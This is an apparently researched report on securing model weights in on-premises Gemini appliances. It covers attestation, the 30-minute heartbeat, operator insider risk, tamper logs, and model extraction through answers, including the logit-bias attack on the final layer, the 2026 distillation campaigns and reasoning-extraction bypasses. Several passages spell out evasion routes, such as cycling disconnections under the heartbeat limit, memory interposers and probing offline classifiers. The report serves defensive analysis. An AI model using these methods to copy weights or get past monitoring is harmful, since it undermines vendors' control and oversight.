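Customers have the connected server before Google does. According to Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*, they buy it directly from Dell, start it with their own copy of the Ubuntu operating system, and run Google's validation program as root, the account with full privileges. Within 15 minutes, the program produces a hardware report, which customers send to Google before booking a technician. The technician later replaces Ubuntu with Google's software.

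A dishonest customer could alter that report, because the customer controls the system on which the program runs. Dell's Secured Component Verification, which Google requires on every server, gives Google some protection. Dell records the parts at the factory in a signed certificate, so a buyer can check whether the same parts arrived. This check should expose a swapped processor or drive, but it is less likely to expose a memory interposer, since the original memory module would still be there with its usual identity.

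Google's instructions set no limit on how long the customer may keep the server before the visit. The technician can look inside the case, but someone who has already extracted an attestation key doesn't need to leave anything there.

The other two versions avoid this problem because the vendor or its partner can record the machine's identity and condition before the customer touches it. Google plans for a hardware maker to ship complete racks to air-gapped sites, and Cirrascale installs Gemini before it delivers the appliance.

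Google also limits the risk by choosing its customers. As of May 2026 it offered the connected version in 15 countries and only for evaluation and testing. Customers could not show its output to third parties.

Repairs give people more chances to open the machine. Google Cloud's *Support for Distributed Cloud connected* excludes hardware that customers buy elsewhere, so Google specifies three years of Dell support with a technician on site the next business day.

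Google monitors some of its other connected machines more closely. According to Google Cloud's *Security best practices*, these servers have an intrusion sensor that immediately notifies both Google and the customer if an unauthorised person opens the case. The firmware disables USB and similar ports except during servicing. Before an on-site repair, the technician removes the drives and either leaves them with the customer or wipes them and has them destroyed.

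Google doesn't list such an alert for the Gemini server. Even if the server had one, Google would have to tell an attack from a repair, probably by asking the customer.

### The heartbeat

After installation, the connected server and Google maintain what Google Cloud calls a heartbeat, a regular exchange that confirms the attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the CVMs shut down and stay off until it resumes.

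This is strict compared with Google's other connected products. According to Google Cloud, ordinary programs on those machines can keep running without a connection for up to seven days, which is 336 times as long.

The heartbeat makes a stolen server nearly useless for running Gemini. A thief has to unplug the server to take it, and the model shouldn't run for long afterwards without contacting Google. A customer who isolates the server in a laboratory can use the model for only half an hour. If a contract ends or Google suspects an attack, Google can presumably shut the model down remotely by not responding to the heartbeat.

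The heartbeat gives much less protection against a customer who leaves the network cable in. A memory interposer can record traffic inside the server while the heartbeat continues normally. The heartbeat also confirms only that the server can reach Google, not where the server is. Unless Google checks the location another way, someone could move the server to a laboratory with an internet connection, where it could resume contact.

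Because the limit applies to consecutive minutes, a customer could disconnect the server for 29 minutes, reconnect it for one and repeat this all day. The server would be offline about 97 percent of the time without shutting down. Google would probably notice this pattern, but bad connections also cause short interruptions.

Half an hour is also long enough for one of the server's 100-gigabit links to carry 56 copies of the 400-gigabyte example model. An attacker would still need the weights in readable form, but one who had them could copy them to another computer before the shutdown. That copy needs no heartbeat, so it would keep working after Google turned off the original.

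Google doesn't say which software enforces the shutdown. If the host sends the shutdown command, a customer who takes over the host could simply not send it, but they couldn't easily keep the CVM running if it has its own shutdown timer.

This protection causes downtime for honest customers. An internet outage of 31 minutes stops the model even if everything in the building works. For connected machines in general, Google may wait to tell a customer about a complete disconnection until it has confirmed that the fault won't resolve by itself, and by then Gemini may already be off. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints*, customers also have to contact their Google representative if attestation fails or the local service that answers requests goes down.

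### People in place of a connection

At an air-gapped site, Google must use people or time-limited permissions to replace some of the heartbeat's functions. The most important of these people are the infrastructure operators. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* assigns them nearly all the work of running the platform, including testing and setting up the hardware, installing updates, monitoring the security logs and responding to incidents.

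According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Zero Trust Strategy* (2025), the operator can be Google, a third party the customer trusts or the customer itself, depending on the customer's sovereignty rules. Customers can also choose a combination of Google and a partner, and can specify the operators' citizenship and security clearances (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*).

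These requirements mainly protect the customer. A clearance shows that a government trusts someone with its secrets. If that government wants to copy Gemini, a cleared operator may be more willing to help than an outsider. A partner's staff may also have divided loyalties, because the partner depends on both Google and the customer for business. Google's own employees are the safest choice for protecting the weights, but some ministries won't admit them.

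Google also makes it difficult for one operator to act alone. Emergency access requires approval from several people, and two people must be present. The extra privileges are temporary, the system records what the operators do, and someone resets the account afterwards. Configuration changes also need several approvals, and the system automatically reverses unauthorised ones. Ordinary sessions end after about 15 minutes of inactivity and last at most 12 hours.

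The approval requirement should work well against one dishonest employee. But if the customer employs all the approvers, a manager could order them to cooperate. Requiring a Google employee's approval for every sensitive change could prevent this, but Google doesn't say that Gemini sites work this way. The requirement also covers only actions taken through accounts, so it doesn't stop someone from attaching a device to a memory slot, which doesn't require logging in. *Defending sovereign workloads* (Banasik and Byrd, 2024), by two Google product managers, lists insider threats, physical compromise and hardware-based malware among the risks to air-gapped clouds.

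Inspections could reduce some of the physical risk. Google Cloud describes a site survey before delivery to check space, power, cooling and connectivity, but its main documents on the air-gapped product don't mention regular later visits to look for tampering. A vendor could require such visits in its contract. If an inspector came once a year and an attack were equally likely on any day, the inspector would find a permanent alteration six months after it was made, on average. An attacker who removed their device before the visit might leave only a broken seal, or no trace.

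A vendor could also issue a key that expires, so that the local key service would stop releasing the weights after a certain date unless someone brought in a new permission first. Google doesn't describe such a system for air-gapped Gemini, but it has a related one for customers' data on connected machines. Customers who manage their own storage keys can set a period during which a restarted machine may rejoin the others while offline. Google warns that the machine can do this even if the customer has meanwhile disabled or deleted the key.

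A vendor would face the same problem with the weights. If a permission lasts 30 days, a customer who has just renewed it can keep restarting the model for almost a month after the vendor decides to end the service, which is 1,440 times as long as the heartbeat allows.

### Replacing the whole server

For customers who can never connect, Cirrascale delivers each new version of Gemini by replacing the server and purging the old one. The certified Dell server for the connected version weighs 113 kilograms and contains eight expensive GPUs, so replacing a server for every update is laborious.

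But it also gives the vendor its hardware back. Cirrascale or Google could inspect the old machine for signs of tampering and stop accepting its attestation key. The replacement could have a newer processor that corrects a flaw no software update could fix. If customers received a new model every six months, nobody could study the same machine for longer than that.

The purge could undo some of this benefit. Driggers's description suggests that it happens before the server leaves, which reassures a bank with client records on the machine. But if it also erases the logs, the vendor loses evidence of what happened during those six months. A vendor should therefore keep a protected log that contains no customer data and survives the purge.

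Cirrascale also lets customers buy the hardware, which may complicate the swap. It hasn't explained whether a customer who owns the server must give it up, or who pays for its replacement.

### Late patches and missing logs

Google can update the connected server itself, but at an air-gapped site it depends on the operator. Google tests and releases each patch, someone carries it in on a secure device, and the system installs it automatically. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* gives operators 60 days after publication to apply new feature releases or minor versions. Security patches have separate targets. If Google can't fix a critical flaw in an old version, it may require the customer to move to a newer one.

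If the repair came only in a new minor release, an operator could therefore follow the rules and still run a vulnerable version for two months. The total exposure is longer because it includes the time Google needed to prepare the release after someone discovered the flaw. Many operators would have legitimate reasons to use all 60 days, such as testing the release on a system that must not fail, but a dishonest one could use the time to exploit the flaw.

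Google Cloud supports each minor version for a year, so an operator who falls far behind on updates loses support. Google can't install releases remotely, but expiring verifier data, as described earlier, could keep the model from restarting on an outdated machine.

Logs have a similar weakness. Google's air-gapped platform puts them in storage that nobody is supposed to be able to alter, and copies them to a monitoring system with more than 1,200 custom tests for suspicious activity. Google's staff watch around the clock at sites Google runs, but when the customer runs the site, the people reading the alerts may work for the person who caused them. Google then sees only what the customer lets out of the building, which may be nothing at a classified site. Google also can't see the questions users ask, which matters for attacks that copy a model through its answers.

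A vendor could at least detect changes to old logs with a hash chain. Let *eᵢ* be the newest entry and *hᵢ*₋₁ the previous fingerprint. The machine computes

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

where H is a hash function. Changing or deleting an earlier entry changes every later fingerprint. If the customer regularly sends the vendor the latest value of *h*, only 32 bytes long, an inspector can later check the full log on site without taking it away. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entries, so a secretive customer might agree to release it. But the chain can't show an event that the machine never recorded, such as someone attaching an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

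### Whether the vendor can see the customer's data

Customers may worry about the privacy of their own data. If Google administers a server inside a hospital, its staff might be able to read the patient records that doctors give to the model. At air-gapped sites, Google addresses this by giving only the platform administrator, who works for the customer, the right to grant access to customer data. The infrastructure operator has more power over the machine but isn't supposed to be able to grant that access.

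On the connected server, the CVM should hide the prompts from the host's administrators, just as it hides the weights, because neither side's administrators can read its memory.

Attestation can let both sides check which software image the appliance is running. The vendor checks the image's measurement before releasing the key, and the customer can check the same measurement before sending a prompt. A match confirms that the image is the one the customer agreed to, with no added program that copies the customer's documents. If either side changes the image, the other can refuse to continue.

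Checking the image is harder for the customer than for Google, which wrote it and knows what the measurement represents. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model provider, or against an application that records prompts. It says the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network routes and logging rules without reading all of each other's source code. For sensitive data, it suggests a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, in which an independent party compiles the source and checks that the result matches the image.

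Google's instructions for the connected server describe attestation to Google but describe no way for customers to check the evidence themselves. The sample requests also turn off the usual check of the server's certificate, so a program that copied them could send its prompts to another machine posing as the server. Customers would need to restore that check before using real data.

The customer also has to allow some outgoing traffic. Google's firewall list includes a "recitation check service" alongside attestation and model downloads. In Google's cloud products, recitation checks look for answers that repeat existing text too closely. Google says the connected server lets customers keep all their data on their own premises, but the list doesn't show what the server sends for this check. A hospital or bank should ask whether the server sends any part of the model's answers, which may quote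 confidential documents from the prompt.

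## Copying a model through its answers

Encrypted memory, attested key release and tamper-responding enclosures keep the weights inside the machine, but the answers have to come out in readable form because the customer is paying for them. A customer can save them all and train another model on them. This doesn't require opening the case or altering the software, so neither a tamper sensor nor attestation would detect it. Security modules have a similar weakness. Researchers got keys out of IBM's 4758 using only commands that it allowed.

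Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a common and legitimate method that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically distilling someone else's model without permission.

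The result is a new model with its own weights that imitates the original mainly on the kinds of task in the training data. Working out the original weights from the answers is much harder. In 2024 researchers recovered the weights of one layer in each of several commercial models.

### One layer for a few dollars

The last step of a language model turns *h* numbers, its internal summary of the text so far, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

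*z* = *Wg*

Here *g* is the summary, *z* is the list of scores and *W* is a matrix of weights with *h* columns and one row per token. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the *h* columns of *W*. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is usually a few thousand. Someone who collects more than *h* lists will find that only *h* of them are independent, which reveals *h*, the model's width. A standard matrix decomposition of the same lists then gives *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

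Commercial interfaces didn't return the full list of scores, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a way to rebuild it. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias *B* to the scores of chosen tokens, so that the model would favour or avoid certain words. A large bias could push any four tokens into the top five, next to the model's usual favourite *R*. If *yᵢ* and *y_R* are the log-probabilities that come back, then

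*zᵢ* − *z_R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

and each query reveals four more scores relative to that of *R*.

The researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200, and the researchers estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost $2,000. They didn't extract that layer. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 model's width.

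One layer is a small part of a model. In the open model LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, *W* has 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because the operations between them are non-linear.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Removing the bias would prevent the attack, and refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an efficient method for copying a class of simpler language models, including early ones such as hidden Markov models, but this is still far from copying the inner layers of Gemini.

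The two companies could close this route centrally for all their online customers, but an air-gapped appliance keeps its old interface until someone carries in an update. A vendor should therefore leave such features out unless the customer needs them.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Distillation can be done through a model's ordinary interface, but it requires many answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

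Anthropic then accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's early count as 28.8 million exchanges and over 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September the count was more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At its peak the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

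These figures come from the targeted company. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory that month. They wrote that six Chinese companies had taken "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. IP addresses also helped Anthropic identify who was behind the campaigns, and some request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Individual prompts often looked harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, but tens of thousands of variations on that request from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

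A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 would have been even harder to spot from a single account. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each. The attackers wanted the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July but didn't stop the operation until 28 July, when it involved 15,000 users. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but didn't publish evidence.

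OpenAI also looks for users who score the model's answers or generate synthetic data in bulk, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week.

All of this detection relied on the vendor seeing the traffic. At an air-gapped site that the customer runs, Google sees none of it. The customer also doesn't need fake accounts, shared credit cards or proxies, so most of the clues would never exist. NSA, CISA and FBI advise vendors to watch for "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", but an inspector would learn little from the volume of use, because enterprises buy appliances to use them heavily.

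It is less clear what Google could see on the connected server. Google could count requests if the software reports them, but the CVM should hide the prompts. Cirrascale's appliance may have no saved conversations, since VentureBeat reported that it clears user sessions automatically unless the customer chooses to keep them.

### What one appliance could produce

Suppose that a server with eight GPUs produces 5,000 tokens a second when it is serving many requests at once. This rate is an assumption, not a measurement of Gemini. In a day the server would produce

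5,000 × 86,400 = 432 million tokens

or about 158 billion in a year. At that rate it would pass a billion tokens, the unit in which the US agencies describe the Chinese campaigns, in a little over two days.

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so comparing its figures with the appliance's output requires a second assumption, that an average answer has 1,000 tokens. One appliance would then need the following times to produce as many exchanges as each campaign.

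| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Time for one appliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 8 hours |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 8 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 30 days |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 350 days |

Coding agents often produce longer answers than this, and the times would grow in proportion. The largest campaigns also seem to be too big for a single server. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. The appliance would take more than six years to generate one trillion tokens, although Anthropic's total probably includes the text that distillers sent as well as the answers.

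Price limits distillation online, because the distiller pays for tokens or has to spread the work over many subscriptions. Cirrascale offers per-user licences and per-token billing, but also flat "all-you-can-eat" pricing per appliance. Under the flat price, another million answers cost the customer only electricity, though generating them could displace other work. The machine may often be idle at night anyway, and eight hours overnight would yield 144 million tokens. Cirrascale's chief executive, Driggers, recommends running AI agents during off-peak hours, so heavy overnight use wouldn't look odd.

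### Defences that don't need the vendor to watch

The vendor can put some limits into the software inside the CVM, which a customer can't alter without failing or forging attestation.

The simplest limit is a quota, but one tight enough to hinder a distiller would also hinder an honest customer. A limit of 50 million tokens a day would cut the assumed capacity by nearly nine tenths but still allow 18 billion tokens a year, more than the whole MiniMax campaign would have produced at 1,000 tokens an answer. The vendor would also have to store the count so that it survives a restart and the customer can't roll it back by restoring an old copy of the disk.

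The software could instead try to recognise distillation. 许 describes a classifier that Anthropic uses to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as asking for it in another language. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. A vendor could run a similar classifier on site, but Anthropic backs its online one with penalties. It has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack, charges for blocked requests and gives persistent offenders lower limits. An air-gapped customer could keep testing new wordings for months on a classifier that nobody updates. Carlini and colleagues had already noted that attackers can often get around such detectors.

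Withholding information is more promising, because it works whether or not anyone is watching. Leaving out log-probabilities and the bias blocks the 2024 attack, and most users lose little. Withholding the full reasoning also makes distillation less effective. Anthropic trained one model on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second scored 71.8 percent. The summaries were clearly worse training material, but the model trained on them was still useful for programming.

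A model's hidden reasoning has to stay hidden even when someone writes clever prompts to extract it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that tried to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the protection is in the interface, which drops the stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. An appliance could do the same offline. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this estimate covers reasoning tokens, not ordinary answers.

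A low success rate protects an appliance less than it protects an online service, because failed attempts are free. If OpenAI's 0.2 percent applied to every attempt, and each attempt used 1,000 tokens, the example server could make 432,000 attempts a day and extract 864 pieces of reasoning. At the old rate of 54.0 percent, it could have extracted about 233,000, so the defence would still be well worth having.

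O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Hiding it is a serious drawback for a bank or a ministry, which may have to explain what its software did. A vendor could show the reasoning only for a few audited tasks, though it would have to enforce that limit too.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. On an appliance this seems a bad idea. If the software wrongly flagged a hospital, doctors would get degraded answers, and nobody at the vendor could notice the mistake.

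That leaves logs that the vendor's staff read when they visit. A secretive customer might accept a log that omits prompts and records only tokens per day, the share of requests that follow the same template, and attempts to extract reasoning. Sealing the log with a hash chain would expose later edits. But if staff visit once a year, they may find that 158 billion tokens have already left the server, and the vendor can't take them back. It can only end the contract or go to court, assuming it can tell distillation from heavy ordinary use.

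### Whether an appliance makes distillation easier

Distillers don't need an appliance, and most would find one inconvenient. According to the US agencies, the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled online include versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that Google's documentation lists for its connected server. Online access also offers newer models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The owner of an air-gapped rack has to wait for an update. The vendor also knows exactly who that owner is.

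The copy is also weaker than the original, though people disagree about how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. They can be massive for a skill that the distiller has no other way to train, but most distillation is fairly ordinary processing of existing data. The US agencies go much further and call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Either way, a distiller still needs a base model, computers to train it on and people who know how to train it, while someone who steals the weights gets the full model without any of these.

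If a vendor already sells the same model online, determined competitors copy it through its answers anyway, and the appliance therefore only makes copying cheaper and more private. The appliance makes more difference if the vendor keeps the model off the public internet or has spent heavily on monitoring to protect it there. An air-gapped customer can collect answers without being monitored, so the vendor has to decide before delivery how much the machine should reveal.
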